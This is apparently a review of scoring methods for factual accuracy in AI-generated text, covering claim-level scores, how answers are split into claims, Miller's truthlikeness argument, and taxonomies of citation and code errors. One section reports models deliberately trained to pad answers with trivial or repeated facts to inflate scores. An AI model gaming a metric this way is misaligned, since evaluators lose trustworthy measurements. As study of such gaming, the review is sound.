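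A system's FActScore is the average of *S*/*T* over the prompts it answers. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which searches the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts, and counting those refusals as zeros would have lowered its score to 50.0%. Because human checking cost about $4 per biography, the team also built an automatic version, whose scores came within two points of those from human checking.

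The method assumes that the evidence settles every claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source never contradicts itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions.

### A biography in six claims

Suppose a model writes: "Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1815. Her father was Lord Byron. In 1843 she published notes on Charles Babbage's Difference Engine. She died in Paris in 1852." Her notes were in fact about a later machine, the Analytical Engine, and she died in London.

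| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Lovelace was born in London | Yes |
| Lovelace was born in 1815 | Yes |
| Lovelace's father was Lord Byron | Yes |
| Lovelace published notes on Babbage's Difference Engine in 1843 | No |
| Lovelace died in Paris | No |
| Lovelace died in 1852 | Yes |

The biography scores 4/6, or 67%. Binary scoring would give it 0, and a grader who marked whole sentences would give it 50%.

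The 67% is the biography's precision, the share of its claims that the evidence supports. Precision ignores omissions, so a model that wrote only "Ada Lovelace was born in 1815" would score 100%. Recall, the share of required facts that an answer includes, is harder to measure because someone has to decide which facts are required.

SAFE, a method from 2024, avoids that decision by setting a target number of supported claims, *K*. *FactCorrector* (2026), a paper on correcting factual errors, gives the formula for recall as

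*R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1).

SAFE then combines recall with precision, *P*, in a score called F1@K:

F1@K = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

With *K* = 10, the Lovelace biography has a recall of 0.40 and an F1@K of 0.50. The one-claim version has perfect precision but an F1@K of 0.18.

The target *K* is usually the median number of claims in the answers of the models being compared, so a model's score depends on which other models are included. If the other models gave shorter answers and *K* fell to 5, the same Lovelace biography would score 0.73. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models could shift the F1@K of identical answers by more than 0.1.

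### From SAFE to current methods

SAFE also replaced Wikipedia with web search, so it could check topics other than biographies. It rewrites each claim to make sense on its own (changing "she" to "Ada Lovelace", for example) and discards claims that aren't relevant to the question. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only verifiable claims and uses the neighbouring sentences for context, so it doesn't need a separate rewriting step. VeriScore argues that SAFE's relevance check discards many verifiable claims. It has no such check itself, so answers can be padded with irrelevant claims.

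Amatya and colleagues still used VeriScore in October 2026, with ten search results per claim. OpenAI now uses a model with web access to look for factual errors in answers to difficult prompts, including medical, legal and financial ones.

Other recent work has tried to measure recall properly. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) retrieve documents about the question, extract a list of facts from them and have a judge rate each fact's relevance and importance from 1 to 5. Recall is the share of these facts that the answer covers, with or without extra weight for the important ones. They conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. That holds for all six models on biographies, but on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, three had higher recall than precision.

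*Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) separates an answer's main claims from the subclaims that back them, and multiplies each main claim's mark by the average mark of its subclaims. A correct main claim with three of four subclaims right earns 0.75, and a wrong one earns 0 even if all four subclaims are right. This keeps partial credit but stops a model from earning marks for accurate details about the wrong thing. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) object that a flat list of claims can't show whether an answer gives the steps of a process in the right order.

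### What claim scores add

The main argument for partial credit is that binary scoring can give mostly right and mostly wrong answers the same score of 0. In Min and colleagues' example, it would give 0 to both a biography with 66.7% of its claims supported and one with 10%. Scoring each sentence as right or wrong doesn't solve the problem, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

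The floor effect matters when a developer wants to know whether a model has improved. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 35 claims. If a model writing biographies of that length went from getting 80% of claims right to 90%, and errors were independent, the share of its biographies with no errors would rise from 0.04% to 2.5%. In a test of 183 biographies, about five would have no errors, up from none. The claim-level score would show that the error rate had halved.

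Claim scores also show where the errors are. Someone editing the Lovelace biography would know to correct the machine and the place of death and leave the rest alone. Across many biographies, Min and colleagues found that precision fell towards the end of the text and was lower for obscure people. ChatGPT's score dropped from 80% for the best-known group to 16% for the most obscure. Marking each biography right or wrong as a whole could not have shown the decline within the text, and could have shown the gap between well-known and obscure people only if some biographies had passed.

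Partial credit also avoids the penalty that response-level scoring puts on long answers. A longer answer may still score lower because later claims tend to be less accurate, but it then loses marks for errors rather than length.

Although the final score is graded, each claim gets a yes-or-no label. Min and colleagues preferred this to labelling sentences "partially supported", which they thought too subjective. When two annotators labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on which system wrote them.

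But a claim marked "not supported" isn't necessarily false. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity and found that only 13 contradicted a particular sentence in Wikipedia. Five were subjective and three were annotators' mistakes. Amatya and colleagues had two people check 300 of VeriScore's labels. Where the two checkers agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so its precision scores were probably too low. When the team checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the models changed.

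### Length

Critics of partial credit object that it rewards length, and OpenAI deducts points for long answers on HealthBench to correct for this. The company set the deductions by running several models at different levels of wordiness and measuring how much scores rose with length. The deductions range from 0.20 points per 500 characters over 2,000 on HealthBench Consensus to 3.92 on HealthBench Hard, and answers under 2,000 characters gain points at the same rates.

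The table shows each score before and after the adjustment, with the average number of characters in brackets. HealthBench Professional is the version for clinicians.

| | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.9 → 51.4 (1,922) | 50.7 → 53.3 (1,567) | 52.1 → 55.0 (1,514) |
| HealthBench Hard | 21.3 → 22.9 (1,794) | 24.9 → 28.7 (1,523) | 27.1 → 31.4 (1,450) |
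| HealthBench Professional | 40.7 → 38.4 (2,775) | 46.8 → 44.1 (2,920) | 56.6 → 54.0 (2,894) |

On HealthBench, the length adjustment puts Luna ahead of GPT-5.5 Instant, which had led by 0.2 points. It also triples Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 Instant, from 1.2 points to 3.6, so two thirds of the published gain comes from Sol's shorter answers. Rewarding brevity is reasonable if users prefer it, but being brief is different from giving better medical advice. The adjustment also penalizes 500 characters of useful warnings as much as 500 characters of padding.

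HealthBench favours long answers because its checklists mainly measure coverage, whereas precision favours short ones. Amatya and colleagues tested a training method called FAITH that cut the average biography to 0.6 claims. The resulting model had the highest precision of the six compared, 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model, but its recall was 1.9% against 47.2%. On a second set of prompts, most of its answers contained no checkable claims. Its precision there was 10.1% if those answers counted as zeros and 78.1% if they were left out.

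Supporters of partial credit reply that these are reasons to report recall alongside precision, and there is evidence that a model can do well on both without writing very long answers. In Jafari and colleagues' LongFact test, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o-mini made about 38. Gemini's recall was only slightly higher (44.4% against 42.6%), and its precision was much lower (28.6% against 38.6%).

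### How the split changes the score

The Lovelace biography's score depends on how the grader splits it into claims. It scored 67% with one list. A grader who kept each date and place together would have four claims, of which "born in London in 1815" and the one about Byron are right, for a score of 50%. Another grader might start from the first list but split the sentence about Babbage into three claims: that Lovelace published notes in 1843, that they concerned a machine of Babbage's, and that the machine was the Difference Engine. Only the last is false, so six of the eight claims would be right, for a score of 75%.

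Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, found the same effect on a large scale. They used several methods to split existing biographies of 500 people by each of 12 models into claims. The number of claims that matched the text ranged from 20.0 per biography with one method to 42.3 with another, and the FActScores changed too.

Some splitters also invented claims. One based on grammatical analysis turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", and a sentence about a bachelor's and a master's degree into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". When Wanner and colleagues removed claims that the original sentence didn't support, scores rose in most cases, so models had been losing marks for the splitter's mistakes. Even the same method can produce different claims from one run to the next. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the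 same answers and got identical lists less than half the time.

The obvious remedy is to define an atomic claim precisely, but *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) describes the definition as long disputed. Like Wanner and colleagues, it draws on the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who defined an atomic fact as a property of one thing or a relation between things. Wanner and colleagues' version produced the lists averaging 42.3 claims, which make errors easier to locate.

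However, splitting an answer into smaller claims does not always help. A very small claim can lose the context needed to check it, and *The Warrant Gap* (2026) concludes that neither very fine nor very coarse splitting is ideal. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting multiplied the cost of checking by two to four without consistently making the verdicts more accurate. That result concerns whether a whole claim is supported, though, and a grader may still want to split a claim to find out which part is wrong.

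Using the same splitter for every model makes comparisons fairer. It doesn't make 67% a fact about the biography alone.

### Trivial and repeated claims

Padding an answer with trivial truths can raise its score a lot. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained one copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, to write biographies full of trivial facts and another to repeat easy ones. They then scored both models with and without their filter, also called Core.

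| Scoring method | Normal biographies (%) | Trivial facts (%) | Repeated facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 54.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 |
| FActScore with Core | 49.6 | 36.2 | 21.9 |
| SAFE | 61.7 | 84.8 | 80.6 |
| SAFE with Core | 61.3 | 29.6 | 14.5 |

Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached a FActScore of 82.2% when trained to write trivia. With the filter it scored 0.68%.

Core starts from a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists". It estimates the probability of each claim given those statements and weights the claim by −log(probability), so a near-certain claim gets almost no weight and a surprising one gets a lot. It then picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another, which removes repetition. Under F1@K, by contrast, ten supported copies of "Biden is a human" would give perfect precision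 and, with *K* = 10, perfect recall.

The filter also lowers the scores of ordinary answers. On medical questions, the normal model's score fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. *Copying Is Not Grounding* uses a simpler test that discards any sentence a checker can confirm from the question alone.

Jiang and colleagues built their models to cheat, so we can infer little about ordinary models from the size of the effect. Amatya and colleagues' relevance filter took 4 to 15 points off ordinary long answers, but even that is probably an overestimate, because only 55% of the removed claims deserved removal when people checked them. Padding is a serious risk when developers train a model on the score, but a modest one when they only use the score to measure it.

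### Miller's weather

In 1974 the philosopher David Miller raised an objection that a better filter or splitter can't resolve. It comes from the literature on truthlikeness, the study of how one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Karl Popper needed a notion of truthlikeness because he thought science advances through a series of theories that all turn out to be false.

Popper first proposed comparing everything that two theories imply. By his definition, one theory is closer to the truth if it implies more truths without implying more falsehoods, or fewer falsehoods without losing any truths. Miller and Pavel Tichý independently showed that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another by this definition. Suppose a theory implies a falsehood *f*. Adding a truth *t* also adds the falsehood "*f* and *t*". Removing another falsehood *g* while keeping *f* also removes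 "if *f* then *g*", which is true in standard logic because *f* is false. Neither change therefore brings the theory closer to the truth as Popper defined it. Crediting partial truth requires choosing which consequences to count, much as FActScore counts atomic facts.

Tichý suggested counting errors about basic features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains Miller's reply with a simple example. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of "not hot, rainy, windy" makes one error, and "not hot, not rainy, not windy" makes three. Now define two new words:

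- *minnesotan*: hot if and only if rainy
- *arizonan*: hot if and only if windy

Weather is minnesotan if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and arizonan if it is both hot and windy or neither. The true weather is hot, rainy and windy, so it is also minnesotan and arizonan. The first forecast has rain and wind without heat, so it is neither minnesotan nor arizonan. Described as hot or not, minnesotan or not, and arizonan or not, it now makes three errors. The last forecast has no heat, rain or wind, so it is both minnesotan and arizonan, and its only error is about the heat.

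| Forecast | Errors | The same forecast in the new words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | Not hot, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Not hot, not rainy, windy | 2 | Not hot, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | Not hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

With partial credit, the first forecast falls from 67% to 0% and the last rises from 0% to 67%. Both lists have three items, so the reversal isn't caused by splitting one list more finely than the other.

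Logic alone gives no reason to treat "rainy" as basic and "minnesotan" as an artificial compound, because the definitions work equally well in reverse. Someone who grew up with the new words could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if minnesotan".

One reply is that some properties are more natural than others, even if logic doesn't distinguish between them. Heat, rain and wind are real features of the world, while "minnesotan" is a gerrymandered one. But it is hard to know which properties are natural, especially in sciences where researchers are still looking for the basic concepts.

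Tichý later gave a different reply, denying that the two descriptions mean the same thing. In the original vocabulary, "hot, rainy, windy" and "not hot, rainy, windy" are neighbours because they are one change apart. In the new vocabulary, their supposed translations are three changes apart. If a possibility is partly defined by its neighbours, these can't be the same possibilities. But then two groups of forecasters could look at the same evidence and make corresponding predictions, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this hard to accept unless some vocabularies are better than others, which brings back the appeal to natural properties.

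In *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude (Against Miller’s Translation Invariance Demand)*, Raclavský rejects Miller's requirement that closeness to the truth stay the same under translation. On Raclavský's view, closeness to the truth depends on the concepts in use, and this is not a defect.

### What the argument means for counting claims

The same reversal can happen with everyday claims that don't involve unusual terms like "minnesotan." Suppose a train leaves at 9:00 and arrives at 11:00. One model says it leaves at 10:00 and arrives at 11:00, and another says it leaves at 10:00 and arrives at 12:00. If the grader lists departure and arrival times, the first model makes one error and the second makes two. If the grader lists departure time and journey length, the first makes two errors (10:00 and one hour) and the second makes only one, because it has the two-hour journey right. Both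 lists are natural, and each can be worked out from the other.

Miller's argument shows that the number of errors in an answer depends on the choice of claims, which logic alone can't settle. This counts against treating a claim-level score as a neutral measure of how much truth an answer contains. It is also a point in favour of binary scoring, because whether an answer is entirely true doesn't depend on the vocabulary, and both models fail on either list.

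The argument doesn't show that partial credit is arbitrary once a grader has a purpose in mind. Someone meeting the train needs the arrival time, which only the first model got right, while someone deciding whether to bring lunch needs the length of the journey, which only the second got right. If graders choose a fixed list of claims based on what readers will do with the answer, and apply it to every model, they get a clear count.

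## Kinds of error in citations

Graders who check a reference field by field still have to classify the errors they find, and their choice of categories can double a model's measured error rate.

*High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues, 2023) examined all 115 references in 30 short medical papers that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote for the study. It concluded that 54 of the references (47%) cited papers that didn't exist. Another 53 (46%) cited real papers but got at least one detail wrong, and 8 (7%) were entirely correct. ChatGPT's error rate was therefore 47% if only invented papers count and 93% if any mistake does.

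The rate of invented references can be low even when nearly every reference contains an error. In immunology, 1 of 10 references was invented, compared with 7 of 11 in dermatology, but 9 of the 10 immunology references had something wrong with them, as did all 11 in dermatology. Both samples are tiny, so the rates themselves are uncertain.

The 93% also depends heavily on one field, the PMID, which identifies a paper in the medical database PubMed. The prompt asked for each paper's PMID, and ChatGPT got 93% of them wrong. The next most frequent errors, in volume, page numbers and year, affected 60% to 64% of references. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept that the results might have been better if they hadn't asked for the PMID. One of their examples has the wrong year, volume, pages and PMID, so it scores three fields out of seven, but anyone could find the paper from the correct authors,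 title and journal.

### Nine fields and six labels

The most detailed recent count of citation errors is in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which used 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Of these, 393 were highly cited, 347 had few citations, and 191 dated from 2025 or 2026, recent enough that the models were unlikely to have learned them in training.

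They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, for each paper's entry in BibTeX, a standard format for storing references. The request gave the title and first author, much as a researcher would. The models produced 2,793 entries, each with up to nine fields to check: publication type, authors, title, year, venue, volume, issue number, pages and digital object identifier (DOI). Each field received one of six labels.

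| Label | Meaning | Share of fields (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Matches some published version of the paper | 83.6 |
| Missing | Blank, although the record has a value | 10.1 |
| Partially correct | Overlaps with the record, such as a shortened author list | 3.5 |
| Fabricated | Has no traceable source | 1.8 |
| Substituted | Real, but from another paper or the wrong version | 1.0 |
| Not applicable | The record has no value either, such as a preprint's volume | Not counted |

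Simple matching rules settled about 94% of the fields by marking them either correct or missing. A judge model classified the rest. It labelled a field partially correct if the value overlapped meaningfully with the right one. Otherwise, it labelled the field substituted if the value clearly came from a different paper, and fabricated if not.

More than 60% of the errors were fields the models left blank, most often issue numbers and DOIs. Only 6.3% of the fields contained a wrong or incomplete value, so the 16% error rate mostly reflects omissions.

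The matching rules matter as much here as they did for the two NeurIPS references. Models got 91.1% of author fields right but only 80.6% of titles, even though the request included the title. This is because an author field earned the mark if the first author's surname matched, and the request included that surname too, whereas a title could lose the mark over small differences in wording or formatting. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every author's surname to match, author accuracy fell to 79.6%, slightly below title accuracy. Even then, 27% of the entries that lost the mark differed only in how names were written, such as in the handling of accents.

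Accuracy depended heavily on how well known a paper was. Models got 92.7% of fields right for highly cited papers and 65.0% for recent ones. Accuracy on page numbers fell most, from 93.2% to 41.4%. The models had searched the web for more than 97% of the recent papers, so a failure to search can't explain the drop. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that models often find the right paper and then fill in its details from memory instead of copying them. They couldn't confirm this, because the companies' search tools don't show where each value came from.

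### Why half the entries were perfect

Although 83.6% of fields were correct, only 50.9% of entries were correct in every field. That sounds like a steep drop, but it is much smaller than it would be if errors struck at random. The average entry had 8.27 fields that could be scored (23,103 fields in 2,793 entries). With independent errors, the share of perfect entries would be

0.836^8.27 ≈ 0.23.

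The real share of error-free entries is more than twice as high as it would be if errors occurred independently, because the errors are concentrated in fewer entries. The 1,372 faulty entries had about 2.8 wrong fields each. If the same number of errors had occurred independently, they would have affected about 2,160 entries, with an average of fewer than two errors in each.

Some papers are harder than others, so errors would bunch even if those within an entry were unrelated. The same calculation can be run separately for each group of papers, assuming all three groups had 8.27 scorable fields per entry.

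| Papers | Fields correct (%) | Perfect entries if errors were independent (%) | Actual perfect entries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly cited | 92.7 | 53 | 64 |
| Rarely cited | 82.0 | 19 | 47 |
| Recent | 65.0 | 3 | 30 |

Accounting for the three groups raises the expected share of perfect entries only from 23% to about 30%. Errors bunch together mostly within the groups, and most strongly for recent papers, where a model tends to get either the whole entry right or several fields wrong.

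Models also differ in how their errors are spread across entries. Gemini got 88.9% of its fields right and Claude 80.4%, yet almost the same share of their entries were entirely correct (53.6% and 53.0%). Claude's extra errors were concentrated in entries that would have contained an error anyway.

### A swapped paper and a wrong page number

Rao and Callison-Burch describe two patterns of error, one of which is wholesale substitution. The model describes a different paper from the one requested, so several fields fail at once. They asked GPT-5 for a 2016 paper by Yamashita and others on where cancer returns after surgery to remove a kidney and ureter. GPT-5 gave a coherent entry for the wrong paper, with the title, journal and DOI of another 2016 paper on the same disease by the same first author.

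An isolated error leaves the rest of the entry correct. Gemini correctly identified a 2012 NeurIPS paper about social circles but gave its pages as 539–547 instead of 548–556. The range was the right length but started nine pages too early, and a reader would have no trouble finding the paper.

The evidence for the first pattern is how often fields were wrong together. When the venue was wrong, the DOI was also wrong 98% of the time. When the title was wrong, the listed authors were also wrong only 33% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch infer that authors, year and venue are wrong together because the model has retrieved the wrong paper, and they recommend checking those three fields to catch this error.

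Their own counts make that explanation doubtful for most cases. Only 14 of the 1,372 faulty entries (1%) met their definition of a wholesale substitution, which requires at least three substituted fields. Another 895 (65%) had one or two bad fields, and the remaining 463 (34%) had three or more but too few substitutions to qualify. The probabilities also count blank fields as wrong. About 350 venue fields were wrong, but only 99 contained a value that needed the judge, so roughly 70% of the "wrong" venues must have been empty. Entries with several blank fields probably account for much of the bunching.

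On the other hand, 14 is probably an undercount. The judge labelled each field separately, and a volume number alone doesn't show where it came from. In the Yamashita entry, the volume, issue and pages all fit the journal that GPT-5 named, but the judge labelled them fabricated. The entry counted as a swap only because its title, venue and DOI met the three-field minimum. The reported split between fabricated fields (1.8%) and substituted ones (1.0%) is therefore much less reliable than their total.

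The two patterns also respond differently to correction. Rao and Callison-Burch fetched a record for each paper from library databases and told the model to revise its entry. The share of perfect entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The revision fully fixed 58% of the entries with one or two errors but only 2 of the 14 swaps. The instructions may partly explain this, because they told the model to keep its own entry if the two titles didn't match, and a swapped entry has a different title from the record. The overall gain is also somewhat larger than ordinary users could expect, because the lookup started from the right paper's web address or DOI where one was available, and someone asking a chatbot for a reference often has neither.

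### Other ways to sort a reference

Most schemes give the whole reference a single label instead of labeling each field, and they differ on when a flawed reference counts as invented.

Ansari sorted GPTZero's 100 NeurIPS references into five categories:

- Total fabrication (66 references): nothing matches a real work.
- Partial attribute corruption (27): real and false details are mixed.
- Identifier hijacking (4): a working link or preprint number leads to a different paper.
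- Placeholder hallucination (2): template text remains, such as an author called "Firstname Lastname".
- Semantic hallucination (1): the title sounds right for the field, but no such paper exists.

One person did all the sorting, and the categories overlap, since most total fabrications also have plausible titles. To handle the overlap, Ansari gave each reference a main category and a secondary one. This guaranteed that all 100 references would be counted as failing in more than one way, yet the paper presents that result as a critical finding. Rao and Callison-Burch cite the 100% figure as similar to their own finding that errors cluster, but it shouldn't count as support.

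A model may repeat an existing false reference rather than fabricate one. One of the 66 references had already appeared in an early draft of another paper, where it was later corrected. Ansari suggests that a model may have learned the false reference from that draft.

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for tools that check references, classifies errors by location: title errors, author errors (names added, dropped, altered or wholly invented), errors in other details such as venue, year or identifier, and compound errors, which affect two or more fields. Its formula gives the title, authors, identifier, venue and year a 1 or a 0 each and multiplies the five marks. This is the same as the exact-match rule. One wrong field is enough for a citation to count as hallucinated, so the separate rule that compound errors always count changes nothing. The formula ignores formatting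 slips and missing page numbers.

The instructions for the judge model in their checking tool are more lenient. The judge is told to accept shortened author lists and a difference of up to two years between a preprint and its published version, and to base its final verdict on the title and authors. The MuSR reference has the right title, but one of its four listed authors, Kyle Richardson, had no part in the paper. The judge should reject a reference if "a non-trivial subset" of its authors has been replaced. It is unclear whether one name in four meets that threshold, so the tool could pass a reference that counts as hallucinated under the written categories.

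Other schemes use a short scale. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) gave a reference 2 if it was fully correct, 1 if the paper existed but some details were wrong, and 0 if the paper didn't exist, judging existence mainly by the title. GPT-4.1 produced 100 references on computer science topics, and 81 scored above 0. Niimi's reported averages imply that only 17 of those scored 2. The error rate was therefore 19% if only scores of 0 count as errors and 83% if scores of 1 also count, a wider gap than in the 2023 medical study. A score of 1 covers both a reference with one wrong digit and a reference in which only the title is right.

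Misra and Udandarao (2026), in *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs (Student Abstract)*, also use three labels (valid, partially valid and hallucinated), but their abstract doesn't define them. *PseudoBench* (2026), a test of whether AI research agents will write up pseudoscience, uses a judge to flag suspected hallucinations. A single line of the instructions covers both real authors with a title that probably doesn't exist and a real title with the wrong authors, year or venue. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a lenient rule from a 2024 medical study by Chelli and colleagues, which counted a reference as hallucinated only if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong.

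The next table applies these schemes to the two NeurIPS references. The MuSR reference has a real title but the wrong authors and venue. The Paolone reference has real authors, an invented title and the wrong journal. The last row covers only the authors, title, venue and year.

| Scheme | MuSR | Paolone |
|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Real but inaccurate | Fabricated |
| Niimi | 1 | 0 |
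| Ansari | Partial attribute corruption | Partial attribute corruption |
| Shi and colleagues, written categories | Hallucinated (compound) | Hallucinated (compound) |
| *PseudoBench* | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| Chelli and colleagues | Not hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
| Misra and Udandarao | Probably partially valid | Unclear |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Venue substituted, other three correct | Title fabricated, venue substituted, other two correct |

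The hallucination rate for these two references could be 0%, 50% or 100%, depending on which published definition is used. Under Chelli and colleagues' rule, the Paolone reference doesn't count as a hallucination because the first author and year are right, even though the paper doesn't exist.

Under Rao and Callison-Burch's rules, the MuSR reference gets three of the four fields right and the Paolone reference gets two. Strict marking of the same fields gave MuSR only one. Its score rises because the rules accept the first author's surname alone and count the preprint's year as a match. This puts the more useful reference ahead, but mostly by chance, since the rules still give a title no more weight than a year.

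### Invented references after web search

Invented papers have become much rarer in at least some settings. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave medical questions from 20 recent evidence reviews to Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all with web search. They matched 7,676 citations in the 720 answers to real studies. Of these, 232 (3.0%) had an error such as a wrong lead author, year or journal. The rate was 5.9% for Claude, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.2% for Gemini. Another 23 citations, all from Claude, couldn't be traced to any real publication.

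That is much better than the 47% of 2023, though the two studies used different questions and methods. It also looks far better than the 49% of entries that Rao and Callison-Burch found to be faulty when they tested search-enabled models earlier in 2026. Newer models may explain part of that difference, but the task also explains part of it. Liu and colleagues set no citation format and accepted anything that identified the study, even a trial's name. Such a citation has no volume or page number to get wrong, whereas a BibTeX entry loses marks for each one it omits.

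In this scheme, MuSR would be counted with the 232 traceable citations that contain errors. Paolone could be counted as traceable or untraceable, depending on whether the checker thought to search for the nine authors together.

Progress varies by subject. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) reports that under 1% of references were fabricated in its own biomedical tests, but cites a study of mathematical writing in which almost 54% were.

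Models also invent web addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that ten models and research agents, most of them from 2024 or 2025, gave as sources. Between 5% and 18% of the links failed to load, depending on the system. The researchers called a dead link stale if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had a copy, which meant that the page had once existed. They called the rest hallucinated, and these made up 3% to 13% of all links.

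The mix of the two errors varied a lot between systems. Of the links from OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% were dead, and about two thirds of those were stale. GPT-4.1 had 5.4% dead links, none of which was in the archive. A stale link suggests that the system retrieved it from an outdated index, while a link that never existed suggests that the model composed the address itself.

The archive doesn't hold every page, so a real page that went offline before it was archived would count as an invention. This pushes up the hallucination rates, although Rao and colleagues call them lower bounds. The check also doesn't show whether a working link leads to the right page. When the team gave three newer models a tool for testing links, the share of links that failed to load fell below 1%.

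### Real papers that don't support the claim

All these schemes compare a reference with a library record or a web archive, so none would catch a misgrounded claim, which is a claim attached to a real source that doesn't support it. If the NeurIPS authors had cited MuSR with every field correct, for a result that isn't in that paper, the citation would have scored full marks. Liu and colleagues list misgrounded claims as a third kind of citation error, alongside wrong details and untraceable references, but they didn't measure them.

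Jeong's study provides the best recent measurement because it tests the same citations for both existence and support. AI agents answered open biomedical research questions using ten search tools and cited papers by identifier. Of 4,863 citations, only 0.7% failed to lead to a real paper. A judge model classified 15.9% of the rest as not supporting the claim, and a judge from a different model family classified 10.6% that way. A check for existence would therefore have caught about 34 bad citations and missed about 500 to 770.

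Human experts haven't yet confirmed the judges' verdicts, and the gap between the two judges is large. The rate also mixes two different mistakes. A model can give the wrong identifier for a source that supports its claim, or it can cite the right paper but misreport what it says. Jeong's main example is closer to the first. A model states that a Covid vaccine was about 91% effective and names the right trial, but the identifier it gives belongs to a study of eye disease. The figure is roughly right, and a reader who searched for the trial by name would find the support.

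*MagTrace* (2026), a study of AI systems that track findings about magnetic materials, reports how often citations had a more serious error, in which the abstract of a real cited paper contradicted the claim. This happened for 17% of citations when the model worked from memory (21 of 122), 5% when it made a single search (65 of 1,274) and 7% for a full search agent (36 of 550). Searching lowered the rate, but the full search agent did no better than a single search. These rates leave out papers with no abstract to read. They also leave out abstracts that didn't address the claim, which were more common than contradictions in both search conditions.

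Studies that count every unsupported statement report much higher error rates. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 of the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results for medical questions. An automated checker found that the cited page supported only 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could score. The checker was stricter than human coders, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7%, plus or minus about 12 points. Nearly 5,000 other factual statements had no citation.

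Citation error rates also depend on whether statements or whole answers are scored. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a study by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which 50% to 90% of the answers from seven models lacked full support from their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked full support. The same paper cites van Dort and Heuss (2026), who examined the internals of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. The presence of a citation is therefore poor evidence that the model used the paper.

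A source can also support only part of a claim. It may show that a drug lowers blood pressure when the claim is that the drug lowers blood pressure and prevents strokes. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical claims, has a judge choose among four verdicts: fully supported, partially supported, not supported and contradicted. Its summary measure is all-or-nothing, and counts a claim only if at least one of its quotations appears in the cited source and the valid quotations together support every point. A system that reports only "supported" or "unsupported" would have to put the drug claim in one group or the other, and two studies that chose differently could report very different rates for the same answers.

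People make this kind of error too. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a paper on software for checking manuscripts, cites a review by Mogull (2017) that pooled 15 studies of published articles and estimated that 14.5% of citations misreported their source. Most of these were major errors, in which the source contradicted the claim, did not support it or was unrelated to it. Jeong's range of 10.6% to 15.9% is close to that estimate. The methods differ too much to conclude that AI agents now cite as accurately as researchers do, but a misgrounding rate of zero is the wrong benchmark.

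## Kinds of error in code

Graders usually check a program by running it against a set of unit tests, each of which gives the program an input and compares the output with the right answer. Scoring is usually all-or-nothing, so a program that fails one test gets the same 0 as a program that fails them all.

The alternative is to report the average share of tests passed. Suppose a model writes four programs for problems with 10 tests each, and they pass 9, 9, 9 and 10. The model's average is 92.5%, but its score under the strict rule is 25%.

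*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early benchmark of 10,000 problems collected from coding websites, and reported both the share of tests passed and the share of problems solved. The best model, GPT-Neo, passed 10.15% of the tests on average but solved only 1.12% of the problems. In the hardest group, it passed 6.54% of the tests but solved none of the problems. In the middle group, GPT-Neo passed more tests than the larger version of GPT-2 (9.85% against 9.11%) but solved fewer problems (0.57% against 0.70%, a gap of about four problems in 3,000).

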